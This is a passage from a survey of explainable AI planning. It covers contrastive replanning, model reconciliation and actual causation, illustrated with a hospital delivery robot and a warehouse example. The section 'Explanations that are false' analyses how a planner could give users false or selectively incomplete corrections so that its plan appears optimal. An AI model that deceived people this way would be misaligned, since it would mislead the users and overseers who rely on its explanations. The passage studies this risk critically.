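$$c^*(\Pi \times \varphi) \ge c^*(\Pi),$$

and the gap between the two sides is the price of insisting on the foil. Insisting on the corridor costs 1.

To forbid an action, the compilation adds a fact that is true at the start and that the goal requires, and has the forbidden action make it permanently false. If the nurse asks why the robot went to the hall at all, the system forbids that move, and the planner again returns the corridor plan at 9. Other compilations reverse the order of two actions or restrict an action to a time window.

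To answer "why this action here, rather than that one?", the system uses the 2017 insertion method. It keeps the plan up to that point, applies the user's action and replans from there. In the warehouse example, robots called Tom and Jerry carry pallets to shelves, and a robot has to set up a shelf before anyone can unload there. If the user wants Tom to load a pallet instead of setting up a shelf, no plan can reach the goal from there, because both robots then hold pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot can't set up a shelf while carrying something.

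### A forced action with nothing to do

Adding an action to a plan doesn't give it a purpose. In the warehouse, the original plan takes 20.003 minutes. If the user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, where no pallet needs to go, the planner sends Tom to set it up and then continues as before. The user was asking about a way of using the shelf, but the hypothetical plan, which takes 23.004 minutes, only adds a setup action that could be removed without harming the plan.

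Krarup and colleagues therefore designed a stricter compilation that requires a causal chain from the forced action to a goal. It marks the facts that the forced action makes true, passes the mark on through later actions that use those facts, and accepts a plan only if the mark reaches a goal. In the resulting plan, which takes 29.003 minutes, Tom carries a pallet to shelf 4, puts it down, picks it up again and takes it to its proper destination.

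The plan technically meets the requirement, since nobody could unload at shelf 4 without setting it up. But the plan would still work if setting up the shelf, unloading and reloading were all removed, so the three actions are redundant as a group. To rule this out, the system would have to find each redundant group, forbid it and plan again until it found a plan with no such group or no plan remained. The researchers leave this to future work. They also doubt whether it is always desirable, because a user may want to know if the plan has room for an extra action that serves none of the stated goals.

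### How long the answers take, and what users made of them

Krarup and colleagues built the method as a wrapper around an existing planner, an arrangement they call Explainable Planning as a Service. The wrapper takes the task, the plan and the question, and gives the restricted task to the same planner that produced the original plan. It then uses VAL to check the new plan against the original task, so a user who trusts the planner and the task description does not have to trust a second model. The screen shows the two plans side by side and colours actions by whether they are new, removed, rescheduled or unchanged.

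A conversation needs quick answers, so the researchers measured how long the questions delayed planning. They took 12 problems from planning competitions and generated 840 random questions, ten of each type per problem. For every problem, the median increase in the time to a first plan was below 4 seconds. Individual restrictions added as much as 117.4 seconds or saved as much as 245.02 seconds, because a constraint can also steer the search away from a dead end.

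The medians leave out failures. The planner found no plan within the limit, usually three minutes, for 86 of the 840 restricted tasks. Thirty of these failures came from the 120 questions that removed an action. Some of the removed actions may have been necessary for any solution, like picking up the parcel. In a second test, the researchers added up to twelve random constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. The planner could still solve 20 of them within five minutes with all twelve constraints in place. On three problems it failed at the fifth constraint or earlier, and five is roughly the number of questions that users of the full system asked in the study that followed.

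That study gave the warehouse plan to 20 volunteers, mostly students, engineers, software developers and academics, in two randomly assigned groups of ten. Both groups could ask questions and saw the hypothetical plan next to the original, but only one group saw the coloured differences and highlighted costs. People with highlighting averaged 5.1 questions and 24.2 minutes, compared with 3.7 questions and 21.1 minutes for people without it. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 ("somewhat agree") with highlighting and 3 ("neutral") without.

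Everyone in the study had contrastive plans, so it tested only the highlighting. It measured whether people felt satisfied, not whether they understood the plan. The reported significance also looks too strong. Krarup and colleagues give a t-value of 5.57 and a p-value of about one in ten million, but with 20 people that t-value would give a p-value of roughly 3 in 100,000. The test probably treated each person's answers to the separate items on the scale as independent, which they are not.

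In written comments, participants found the comparisons useful, but several wanted reasons. One expected a good explanation to include "the logic behind the reason that a specific action has been decided", and another would have preferred a sentence.

### Putting the difference into words

When two plans are only highlighted, the reader has to work out what the differences mean. Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues (2025), in *Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans*, try to state the conclusion in text. They start with two finished plans, and the user doesn't have to supply a foil. For example, if someone asks a robot for "a drink", the robot can plan to bring tea or cola. The tea plan has 6 tasks, a cost of 27 and a duration of 27 seconds, whereas the cola plan has 8 tasks, a cost of 59 and a duration of 59 seconds.

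Their system stores this information in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations. Rules compare the plans on each quality and add relations such as "is cheaper plan than" or "is faster plan than". An algorithm called ACXON then collects the stored knowledge about both plans, discards what they share and builds a text from the rest. At the lowest level of detail, it uses only relations between the plans, such as that tea is cheaper. The next level adds facts about each plan. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues report that the texts use less knowledge than those of an earlier algorithm that narrated each plan in full, and so take less time to communicate.

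Under the example rule for an overall verdict, one plan is better than another only if it is better in every quality. If the qualities conflict, the system draws no conclusion. Tea is better in all three qualities. In the delivery task, the hall plan has a lower cost, 8 against 9, but both plans have four actions, so the rule does not make the hall plan better on cost and number of tasks. Users can replace the rule, for instance by giving cost more weight, but then the explanation also has to justify the weights. The explanation can only cover plans that have been generated, so this method complements replanning.

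### Plans with continuous change

Sarwar's thesis extends contrastive explanation to hybrid systems, where quantities such as the delivery robot's battery charge change continuously. Its framework follows the same pattern of changing the model and planning again. The thesis became widely available in 2026, but the framework dates from a 2020 conference paper by Sarwar, Rajarshi Ray and Ansuman Banerjee.

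Some of the foils are new. A user can ask why an action occurs as often as it does, or why the plan takes so long or has so many steps. The nurse could ask why the robot recharges twice rather than once, or why the delivery couldn't be quicker, without naming any other action. A tool based on the framework looks for the best contrastive plan by bisection, repeatedly adjusting the constraint and replanning to narrow down the best value the planner can reach. The tool works with two planners for hybrid systems, and users can compare the explanations they get with each.

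When the planner finds no plan for "recharge only once", one recharge may be too few, or the planner may have missed a solution. Sarwar therefore adds bounded reachability analysis, which checks whether any behaviour of the system within a set bound can reach the goal. A negative result proves that no plan exists within that bound, though a longer one may.

### Worse, but why?

A comparison can show that the alternative is worse without explaining why. Fox and colleagues encountered this problem in their demonstration with two exploration rovers. In the original plan, Rover0 takes a rock sample and the mission lasts 53.003 time units. To answer why Rover1 doesn't take the sample, they removed Rover0's sampling action and planned again. The new plan took 63.006 units and left all the work to Rover1. They concede that "it leads to a worse plan" is not a very satisfactory answer, because it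 doesn't explain why Rover1 does everything.

The researchers then asked that question too, by requiring at least one action from Rover0. The planner added one drive between two waypoints and left the rest of the plan unchanged. When they required Rover0 to achieve one of the goals without taking the rock sample, the planner found no plan. This failure narrowed down where to look, but the researchers found the actual reasons by reading the task description. Rover0 can't reach the soil sample, and only Rover1 carries a suitable camera.

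Other hypothetical plans come closer to giving a reason. In the warehouse, Tom leaves shelf 1 after setting it up, which looks like a wasted trip. If the user forbids the trip, the plan takes 23.502 minutes instead of 20.003, and Tom delivers the second pallet himself. An attentive user can work out that Tom would block Jerry if he stayed. The corridor plan is just as helpful to a nurse who believes the fire door is open, because it includes unlocking the door. A contrast therefore explains something only if the missing fact appears as a visible action and the user notices it. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their display ignores the causal structure of the two plans, and they suggest answers of the form "without A, I needed another way to achieve P, and B was the best one". Instead of showing an example plan, Eifler and colleagues (2020) derive properties that all plans with the foil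 must have, which leads to the study of conflicts among goals.

### When the planner isn't optimal

The delivery robot's "8 against 9" compares the best plan with the best alternative, but most planners for tasks with durations and numbers can't guarantee finding either. Suppose the nurse asks why the robot didn't unlock the fire door, and the planner answers with a plan that unlocks it and then uses the hall anyway. That plan is valid, but it has a cost of 13, which makes her suggestion look worse than it is. Another planner might have given her the best valid plan that unlocks the door, which has a cost of 9.

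If one hypothetical plan beats the original, the original was not optimal. But finding a worse plan proves nothing about the other plans that satisfy the foil, and neither does a planner running out of time. A user told "I tried your idea and it was worse" could easily mistake this report of one attempt for a proof.

In performance tests by Krarup and colleagues, many of the random questions about harder problems led to better plans than the original. The largest gain shortened a plan of 256.171 time units by 84.83, or about a third. In such a case the system should report that the user's suggestion is better and show what improved. The researchers regard such improvements as a benefit, since a sceptical expert can use questions to repair a weak plan. They also object to making optimality a condition for explanation, because optimal planning with time and numbers is undecidable. These are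 fair arguments for using the method to explore plans, but they do not make the cost difference a more reliable explanation of why the system chose the first plan.

### Asking again

They reply to both objections that an answer need not be final. The user can add a second constraint to the first, giving $(\Pi \times \varphi_1) \times \varphi_2$, or go back to an earlier task and try something else. The tasks form a tree with the original at its root, and the user can visit its branches in any order. Krarup and colleagues point out that for every valid plan, some sequence of constraints leaves it as the only solution. In principle, then, a user can always reach the valid plan she had in mind, even if the planner would return a different one.

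This works well for the nurse who received the plan at 13. She keeps the unlocking and forbids the move to the hall. That leaves only the corridor, so even a poor planner returns a plan at 9, provided it adds no needless steps. To look for a reason, she can also force the corridor and forbid the unlocking. No plan then exists, which suggests that the unlocking is necessary.

But the system reports only that it found no plan. It does not mention the lock, so a nurse dealing with a large building might not know which constraint to try next. Some questions don't fit the available constraints. "Why did it take so long to move this pallet?" is about the time between two actions, which the user can shorten only indirectly, by confining each action to a narrower window. Participants in the warehouse study asked between one and ten questions, and the researchers did not record what made them stop.

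A user may stop because she understands why the first plan is good, because she has found one she prefers, or because she has given up. The system can't distinguish these cases because it keeps no record of what she believes about the task. Krarup and colleagues consider the lack of a record an advantage, since nobody has to supply a model of the user, but they acknowledge that she may accept an answer because she has misunderstood it.

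## Model reconciliation from 2017: correcting what the user believes about the task

Contrastive plans can leave a user's misunderstanding in place. In model reconciliation, the planner and the user each have their own model of the task. The system explains its plan by correcting the user's mental model until the plan is optimal in it.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and Kambhampati proposed model reconciliation in 2017, in the first of two papers titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They objected that earlier planners explained decisions in terms of their own model, and that researchers had assumed this "soliloquy" would help the listener too. They cited Kambhampati's own work from 1990 as one example. A soliloquy may be enough for a developer who knows the planner's model thoroughly, but it does little for a nurse who believes the fire door is open and is told that the hall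 is better than the corridor, with a score of 8 to 9.

The proposal assumes that someone who reasons as well as the planner needs an explanation of an optimal plan only if her model of the task differs from the planner's. If the models were the same, she could work out for herself that the plan was the best one possible. When a plan puzzles her, the planner can either switch to one she would expect, which may be worse or impossible, or keep its plan and correct her model.

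The paper's example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. An operator who doesn't know this will think the tucking is a wasted step. If she leaves it out, the robot may topple over. The explanation she needs is that driving requires a tucked arm.

### Two models and a set of true corrections

Write $\mathcal{M}^R$ for the planner's model (R for robot) and $\mathcal{M}^H$ for the human's. $C(\pi, \mathcal{M})$ is the cost of the plan $\pi$ in the model $\mathcal{M}$, and it is infinite if $\pi$ does not reach the goal there. $C^*_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the lowest cost of any plan in $\mathcal{M}$. A model reconciliation problem consists of the two models and a plan $\pi^*$ that is optimal in the planner's:

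$$C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^R) = C^*_{\mathcal{M}^R}.$$

The plan needs explaining if it is not optimal in the mental model, so that $C(\pi^*, \mathcal{M}^H) > C^*_{\mathcal{M}^H}$. An explanation is a set of corrections $\mathcal{E}$ that produces an updated mental model in which the plan is optimal:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{M}} = \mathcal{M}^H + \mathcal{E}, \qquad C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

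To define "correction" exactly, the researchers break each model into small statements: this fact is true at the start, that fact is a goal, this action has that precondition, effect or cost. A correction adds or removes one statement. It may add only statements that are in the planner's model and remove only those that are not. Corrections are therefore "true" in the sense that they agree with the planner's model, which may itself be wrong. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) note in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* that people do not hold PDDL models in their heads, and that the mental model $\mathcal{M}^H$ is also an estimate, the robot's estimate of what the user believes.

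Suppose the nurse thinks that the fire door is unlocked and that each leg of the hall route costs 2 rather than 3. In her model the corridor plan needs no unlocking and costs 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, while the hall plan costs 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. The robot seems to have chosen badly. There are three differences to correct, the door and the two legs. (Strictly, a changed cost takes two edits, one to remove the old figure and one to add the new, but counting it as one does not affect the results.)

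The 2017 paper defines four types of explanation, which select different corrections:

| Explanation | Which differences the system corrects | For the nurse | Hall against corridor afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | All that concern an action in the plan | Each hall leg costs 3 | 8 against 4 |
| Model patch | All | The door is locked and each hall leg costs 3 | 8 against 9 |
| Minimally complete | The fewest that make the plan optimal | The door is locked | 6 against 9 |
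| Minimally monotonic | The fewest that make the plan optimal and keep it so whatever further true corrections follow | The door is locked | 6 against 9 |

The hall plan's actions don't involve the fire door, so from the plan patch, the nurse learns only that the hall is slower than she thought. The gap between the robot's plan and the one she expected then grows from 2 to 4. Under the 2017 paper's most general definition, an explanation must shrink this gap, so the plan patch is not an explanation in this case. The model patch always works, but in a large building it might list hundreds of differences that have nothing to do with the plan.

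A minimally complete explanation is the smallest change that does the job:

$$\mathcal{E}^{\text{MCE}} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E}} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}.$$

It leaves the nurse with the right verdict, but she now thinks that the hall wins by 3 when it wins by 1. The researchers defend this kind of incompleteness by comparing it to school physics, where pupils learn Newton's laws before Einstein's.

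Errors that remain in her model can make the explanation fail later. Suppose she also believes that unlocking the door costs 3 instead of 5. Telling her that the door is locked is still enough, since the corridor plan then costs 7 in her model and the hall plan 6. But if a colleague later mentions that each hall leg costs 3, the hall plan rises to 8 and the corridor looks better again. A minimally monotonic explanation prevents this by also correcting the cost of unlocking. The corridor plan then costs 9 in her model, which is more than the hall plan's 6, or 8 once she learns about the legs.

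A monotonic explanation is never shorter than a minimally complete one, but it may omit corrections that the minimally complete one includes. The Fetch operator also doesn't know that driving requires a lowered torso or that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. The single correction "driving requires a tucked arm" makes the robot's plan optimal. But if she later learns that driving requires a lowered torso, and not that tucking in the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate crouching step. The monotonic explanation gives her both facts about the torso and omits the one about the arm.

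### Searching through models instead of states

To find a minimally complete explanation, the 2017 algorithm starts from the user's mental model and applies one correction at a time. After each correction, an ordinary planner checks whether the robot's plan has become optimal. For the nurse with three wrong beliefs, the robot's plan initially has a cost of 6 and the plan the nurse expects has a cost of 4. Correcting the belief about the door raises the expected plan's cost to 9, and the search stops. The algorithm prioritizes corrections that involve an action in either plan, since no other single correction can change which of the two has the lower cost.

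The search for a monotonic explanation instead starts from the planner's model and puts the user's errors back in, looking for the largest set of errors that still leaves the planner's plan the best one. The nurse's mistakes about the hall legs don't change which plan is best, alone or together. Restoring the nurse's belief that the door is unlocked makes the corridor the better route, 4 to 8, so the system has to mention the door. Once a set of errors makes another plan better, the algorithm skips every larger set that contains it. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the two models, this left 32 to 128 models to examine out of a possible 1,024.

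The 2017 experiments created mental models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects. With ten deletions, minimally complete explanations needed two or three corrections in block stacking and one or two in a planetary rover domain. Plan patches for the rovers contained nine or ten corrections and still could not guarantee that the plan would look optimal. In a logistics domain with five deletions, the shortest complete explanations had four or five corrections, almost as many as correcting every deletion. People's misconceptions are unlikely to be random deletions, so these results demonstrate what the algorithm can do but don't establish how long explanations would be in practice.

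The search can be very slow because every step requires solving a planning task optimally. In another block-stacking experiment, finding a minimally complete explanation took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten. The researchers tried a faster test that accepts a set of corrections if the robot's plan works in the updated model, if either its cost has fallen there or the user's expected plan has failed, and if each of its actions supplies at least one causal link. With this test, the search can stop too early. If the nurse believes that unlocking costs 1, telling her that the door is locked satisfies the test because the plan she expected now fails. But she can add the unlocking action to get a corridor plan that costs 5, which is still less than the hall plan's cost of 6.

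Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, found little agreement on how hard the basic problem is and placed it in the class $\Sigma^P_2$, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems at this level have two nested parts, which here are finding a set of corrections and checking that no rival plan is better once they are made. Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) report in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* that most methods still search blindly and that the few available heuristics are rudimentary. One of their remedies turns the task into a game that existing planners can solve, in which a leader proposes corrections and a follower checks them.

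### What people did with corrections

The second *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* paper, presented at a conference on human-robot interaction in 2019, tested three of the four types of explanation on people. It left out the monotonic type, which matters only across several explanations. In the test scenario, a robot was inside a collapsed building and a human commander was outside with an outdated map.

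In the first study, 22 students played the robot, and each explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve students had to convince the commander that the route was correct and optimal. Most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps, although the researchers had expected them to leave out irrelevant details. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. So people can find the short explanations that the theory favours, but in this study they mostly did so when told to be brief.

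The researchers told participants to mark changes on the map, so the study can't show that people would choose this way of explaining unprompted. Participants largely agreed that the corrections were necessary but were less sure they were sufficient. Many also wrote notes in their own words, some of which compared the route with a particular alternative or added up costs, as a contrastive explanation would.

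In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a route for each of 12 maps and had to judge whether it was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could pass if they were still unsure. Those who asked about the robot's optimal route received a plan patch, a model patch or a minimally complete explanation at random. The paper reports that people who asked for explanations "overwhelmingly" made the right choice. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

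This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. After a model patch or a minimally complete explanation, the right answer was always "optimal", so a participant who believed the robot would have scored as well as one who understood. Only answers given after plan patches could distinguish the two, and only on the four or five maps (the paper gives both figures) where the patches did not prove the route optimal. Participants did well on those maps too. But no group judged the same routes with no explanation, or with contrastive plans instead, so the study doesn't show how much the corrections added.

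The results fit the theory least well on when participants asked for an explanation. When the route was suboptimal on their own map, and so should have puzzled them, participants did not ask about 40% of the time. When the route was optimal on their map, about a third asked anyway. The researchers attribute the first result mainly to people's limited ability to work out the best route, and the second to caution, since the game penalized mistakes. The 2018 preprint adds that participants seemed to fall into two groups, only one of which was particularly risk-averse. It bases the first rate on 382 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced only 324, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

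Sreedharan and colleagues report the same two studies in their 2021 article and draw the same conclusions. They add that they excluded people who did not ask because those people may have been using a model other than the map on their screen. This precaution is reasonable, but it also removes the people for whom the theory's prediction failed.

People may prefer one explanation to another even when both are equally short. Suppose that the corridor is longer than the nurse thinks and costs 5, not 2. The system can tell her that the door is locked, which raises the cost of the corridor plan to 9 in her model, or that the corridor costs 5, which raises it to 7. Either correction makes the hall plan, at 6, the better one in her model, so the algorithm does not rank one above the other. Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Model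 Reconciliation*, tested whether people prefer some kinds of correction to others. In their brief study, which used plans for transporting cargo, participants preferred corrections about the effects of actions. A system could account for this by weighting each kind of correction separately, which the search algorithm already permits.

### When nobody knows the mental model

All these methods require a model of what the user believes. The 2017 paper acknowledges that the robot has no direct access to this model, and assumes it is available in order to focus on the explanations. The assumption is fair in a few settings, such as rescue work, where teams start from a shared blueprint and the robot knows what it has seen since. But a hospital robot has no such record of what a nurse believes about a fire door.

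One reply is to work with a set of possible mental models. Sreedharan and colleagues mark each uncertain statement with the probability that the user believes it. With $k$ uncertain statements there are $2^k$ possible models, and the robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which it works:

$$R(\mathcal{E}) = \sum_{\mathcal{M} \,:\, \pi^* \text{ is optimal in } \mathcal{M} + \mathcal{E}} P(\mathcal{M}).$$

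Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the nurse believes the door is unlocked. The hall plan looks optimal to her only if she knows the door is locked, so saying nothing has a robustness of 0.2. Telling her it is locked has a robustness of 1. The researchers call an explanation conformant if it works in every possible model.

Checking each model separately would soon become impractical, but checking two extreme models is enough. In the most permissive model, every uncertain fact and helpful effect is present and every uncertain precondition is absent. The least permissive model is the reverse. If the plan works in the least permissive model, it works in all of them. If the most permissive model allows no better plan, no other model does either, because every plan that is possible in another model is also possible in that one. With 16 possible models, this method took 292 seconds,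 compared with 936 for finding an explanation for each model in turn.

A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, which can be annoying. The system can avoid this by asking first: "Do you think the fire door is open?" If the nurse says no, the system doesn't need to explain anything. In tests on 30 problems, each with three uncertain statements, these conditional explanations and conformant ones both sometimes took nearly half an hour to compute. A variant that takes the first explanation it finds always answered within 30 seconds, but in one block-stacking problem it produced nine corrections where the conformant explanation had two.

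The same mathematics applies to an audience of several people. The system treats their different models as possible models of one person and looks for a single explanation that satisfies everybody. The nurse and the technician would both be told that the door is locked, even though the technician already knew.

A user's question can also be evidence about her model. If the nurse proposes to pick up the parcel, take the corridor and put the parcel down, her plan has no unlocking step, so she presumably thinks the door is open or has not thought about it. Sreedharan and colleagues describe work that estimates the user's mental model from the foil in this way. This partly answers the argument for contrastive planning that users need not supply a model because their questions are enough.

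An explainer can also do without an explicit mental model. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) trains a simple labelling model that helps the explainer decide which information would be useful. It deals with tasks in which actions have uncertain outcomes. In these tasks a complete explanation may not exist, because the robot may really have run into an unlikely event. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to predict how the user's beliefs differ from the robot's. All these replies replace the assumption of a known mental model with an estimate. If the estimate is wrong, an explanation that is complete by the algorithm's criteria may leave the user as puzzled as before.

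### When the user cannot find the best plan

The theory also assumes that the user reasons as well as the planner. The nurse can compare two routes, but even a person with a perfect model would still have questions about a plan as large as the freight company's. Model reconciliation could not answer them, because her model would need no correction. About 40% of the time, participants in the map study let a suboptimal route pass without questioning it, which suggests that finding the best route can be hard even on small maps.

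Sreedharan and colleagues propose several ways to ask less of the user. The system can accept a plan whose cost in the updated mental model is within some margin $\delta$ of the optimum, on the assumption that the user won't notice a smaller difference. Or it can compare the plan only with the few alternatives she is likely to think of. If she names a foil $\hat\pi$, the requirement becomes much weaker. The plan only has to work and to cost less than the foil in her updated model:

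$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) < C(\hat\pi, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}).$$

The nurse who proposed taking the corridor without unlocking the door then does not need a proof about all possible plans. Once she knows the door is locked, her proposal fails, so its cost is infinite. This makes the explanation easier to follow but less complete, since she may propose a better foil.

Abstraction addresses the same problem by simplifying the model. A newcomer to the hospital may picture the building as places connected by passages, without knowing which doors are locked. Her model is the planner's with the fact "door unlocked" removed from the initial state, the preconditions and the effects. The system can explain the plan by restoring that one fact instead of going through the full model. Abstraction reduces what the user has to think about, but she still has to draw the conclusion herself.

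### Is optimality the right thing to explain?

Many planners can't guarantee optimal plans, and Sarwar, like Krarup and colleagues, questions whether explanations require optimal plans. Users may not care about optimality either. Someone who thinks the hall is closed may only want to know that the robot can get through.

The 2017 definition can be relaxed to some extent. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) uses its weaker form, in which an explanation must narrow the gap between the robot's plan and the expected one but need not close it. In the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, the two sides can agree on any property of the decision. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps optimality in its definition but notes that the algorithms would stay mostly the same under more realistic measures of how far a plan departs from the user's expectations.

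A more thorough generalisation comes from logic. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, represent what the agent and the human know as two sets of formulas, $KB_a$ and $KB_h$. Let $\varphi$ be any statement that follows from the agent's knowledge but not from the human's. An explanation is a set of formulas $\epsilon \subseteq KB_a$ that supports $\varphi$ and makes it follow from the human's updated knowledge:

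$$(KB_h \cup \epsilon) \setminus \gamma \models \varphi,$$

where $\gamma$ contains the old beliefs that she has to give up to avoid a contradiction.

For planning, the formulas state what is true at each time step and what each action requires and changes. Validity and optimality then become separate questions. A plan with $n$ steps is valid if there is at least one way to make all the formulas true in which the agent carries out the plan and reaches the goal. It is optimal if, in addition, the goal is out of reach at every earlier step, whatever the agent does:

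$$\varphi = \neg g_0 \wedge \neg g_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \neg g_{n-1}.$$

Here $g_t$ means that the goal is true at step $t$. This version counts actions and ignores their costs, which changes the delivery example. The nurse believes the corridor plan takes three actions, so the parcel could be at the ward by step 3, and her beliefs do not imply that the four-action hall plan is optimal. When she replaces "the door is unlocked at step 0" with its opposite, every plan needs at least four actions, so the hall plan is optimal. But the corridor plan, which now includes unlocking the door, also takes four actions. The nurse has therefore learned why the hall is an acceptable choice but not why the robot preferred it.

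Vasileiou and colleagues also compare model reconciliation with two existing ideas in logic, abduction and belief revision. Abduction looks for assumptions from which a conclusion would follow. Belief revision adds new information to a set of beliefs while preserving as much of the old set as possible. In one of their examples, only action A can reach the goal from the starting point, but the user thinks only B can. Her formulas, which include the goal being reached, contradict one another. Abduction and belief revision both fail in this case, while the new method finds the faulty formula and replaces it with the agent's.

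Their account involves two parties and aims neither to preserve the user's beliefs nor to correct all of them, so the two may still disagree about things that don't affect $\varphi$. Because $\varphi$ can be any statement, the approach also applies beyond planning. *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) tests an algorithm for it on general logic problems as well as planning tasks. *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* extends reconciliation to uncertain knowledge, where the explanation reconciles the probabilities that the two sides assign to an outcome.

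Correcting the user's beliefs does not resolve a disagreement about values. A nurse who objects to the robot using the hall because it disturbs patients there may have every fact right. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* allows that preferences could count as part of the model. The system could then correct her belief about the robot's objective by telling her that it minimises plan cost and does not take noise into account. That would explain the robot's choice but give her no reason to accept it. In the contrastive approach, she could add a constraint and get a quieter plan.

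### Explanations that are false

The definition separately requires corrections to agree with the planner's model. The 2017 paper points out that without this rule, a planner could generate "alternative explanations" that are false according to its own model. These could still succeed as explanations because the test is whether the plan is optimal in the user's updated model, and false beliefs can make it optimal there.

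A false explanation can do better than a true one by the theory's own standards. Suppose a nurse believes that the door is unlocked, that each hall leg costs 2 and that unlocking costs 1. The shortest true explanation has two parts: the door is locked, and unlocking costs 5. The system could instead tell her that the corridor doesn't lead to the ward. This one false correction makes the hall plan optimal in her model, so the explanation is complete and shorter than the true one. It also still works if she later learns the truth about the door, the unlocking and the hall, and fails only if she learns the truth about the corridor.

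Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, distinguish such lies of commission from lies of omission. By a strict standard, every minimally complete explanation omits something, since it leaves errors uncorrected when they don't affect the verdict. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge the same concern about conditional explanations, in which the system asks questions to find out how little it needs to say. They observe that people also select among reasons when explaining. The omission matters most when the uncorrected error would affect another decision, for instance if the nurse then schedules deliveries as though the hall route cost 6.

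Lies of commission give the planner far more options than true corrections do. This nurse has four wrong beliefs, so there are only 16 possible sets of true corrections. The delivery task has seven facts and six actions. Any fact could be part of the initial state or the goal, and could be a precondition of any action or something the action makes true or false. That makes 140 statements that a lie could change, before counting action costs. With more options, it is more likely that some lie exists, but the shortest one may be harder to find. Huanghua Sheng, Pascal Bercher and Sarath Sreedharan examined the computational difficulty of lying in "How Hard Is It to Lie in Model Reconciliation?", a paper on the programme of *HAXP* 2026, the ICAPS workshop on human-aware and explainable planning held in Dublin in June.

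A system that follows the truth rule can still mislead people. Suppose the technician typed 5 for the cost of unlocking the door when the real cost is 1. The system now tells the nurse, who had the right cost, that unlocking costs 5. The hall plan becomes optimal in her model, although it really costs 8 and the corridor plan costs 5. The 2017 paper says that a person may respond to an explanation by negotiating, for example to have the robot's model changed, but its algorithms only move the human's model towards the planner's.

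## Causal explanation from 2018: actual causes of outcomes and decisions

A nurse who finds the parcel on the ward may ask what got it there. She is asking about an event, which a correct picture of the building wouldn't explain. Since 2018, researchers have applied formal theories of actual causation to such questions. An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome in a particular case, as in "his smoking gave David cancer", rather than the general claim "smoking causes lung cancer".

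Planning researchers now use the word "causal" for three relations. A causal link connects two steps of a plan and exists even if nobody carries out the plan. An actual cause of an outcome is an event in a history, such as the robot putting the parcel down. A cause of the planner's choice is a fact without which the planner would have returned a different plan. For example, the lock on the fire door made the planner choose the hall, though it did not move the parcel.

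*Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts explanation methods for robots by Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Its three rungs are seeing regularities, predicting what an action will do, and imagining what would have happened if something had been different. The paper puts a method based on causal links on the middle rung and the hypothetical plans of Krarup and colleagues on the top one. Most theories of actual causation also belong on the top rung, because in them whether something counts as a cause depends on what would have happened without it.

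### What would have happened otherwise

The simplest theory is the "but-for" test that lawyers use, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone thinks her throw broke it.

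Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 to handle such cases and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. The definition describes the world by variables and by structural equations, which state how each variable depends on others. Write $M$ for the model and $\vec{u}$ for the context, the outside circumstances that fix everything else. The event $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

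1. Both $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ and $\varphi$ are true in the actual case.
2. There are other variables $\vec{W}$, with actual values $\vec{w}$, and an alternative setting $\vec{x}'$ for which
$$(M, \vec{u}) \models [\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w},\ \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\, \neg\varphi.$$
3. No smaller part of $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ meets the first two conditions.

The formula means that $\varphi$ becomes false if we change $\vec{X}$ to $\vec{x}'$ while holding $\vec{W}$ at its actual values. The older versions also allowed other values for $\vec{W}$, which made them count too many things as causes. When $\vec{W}$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

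Suppose the delivery robot has a backup rule: if it does not use the hall, it unlocks the fire door and takes the corridor. Let $H = 1$ mean that it uses the hall, $U = 1$ that it unlocks the door and $D = 1$ that the parcel arrives. The equations are

$$U = \neg H, \qquad D = H \vee U,$$

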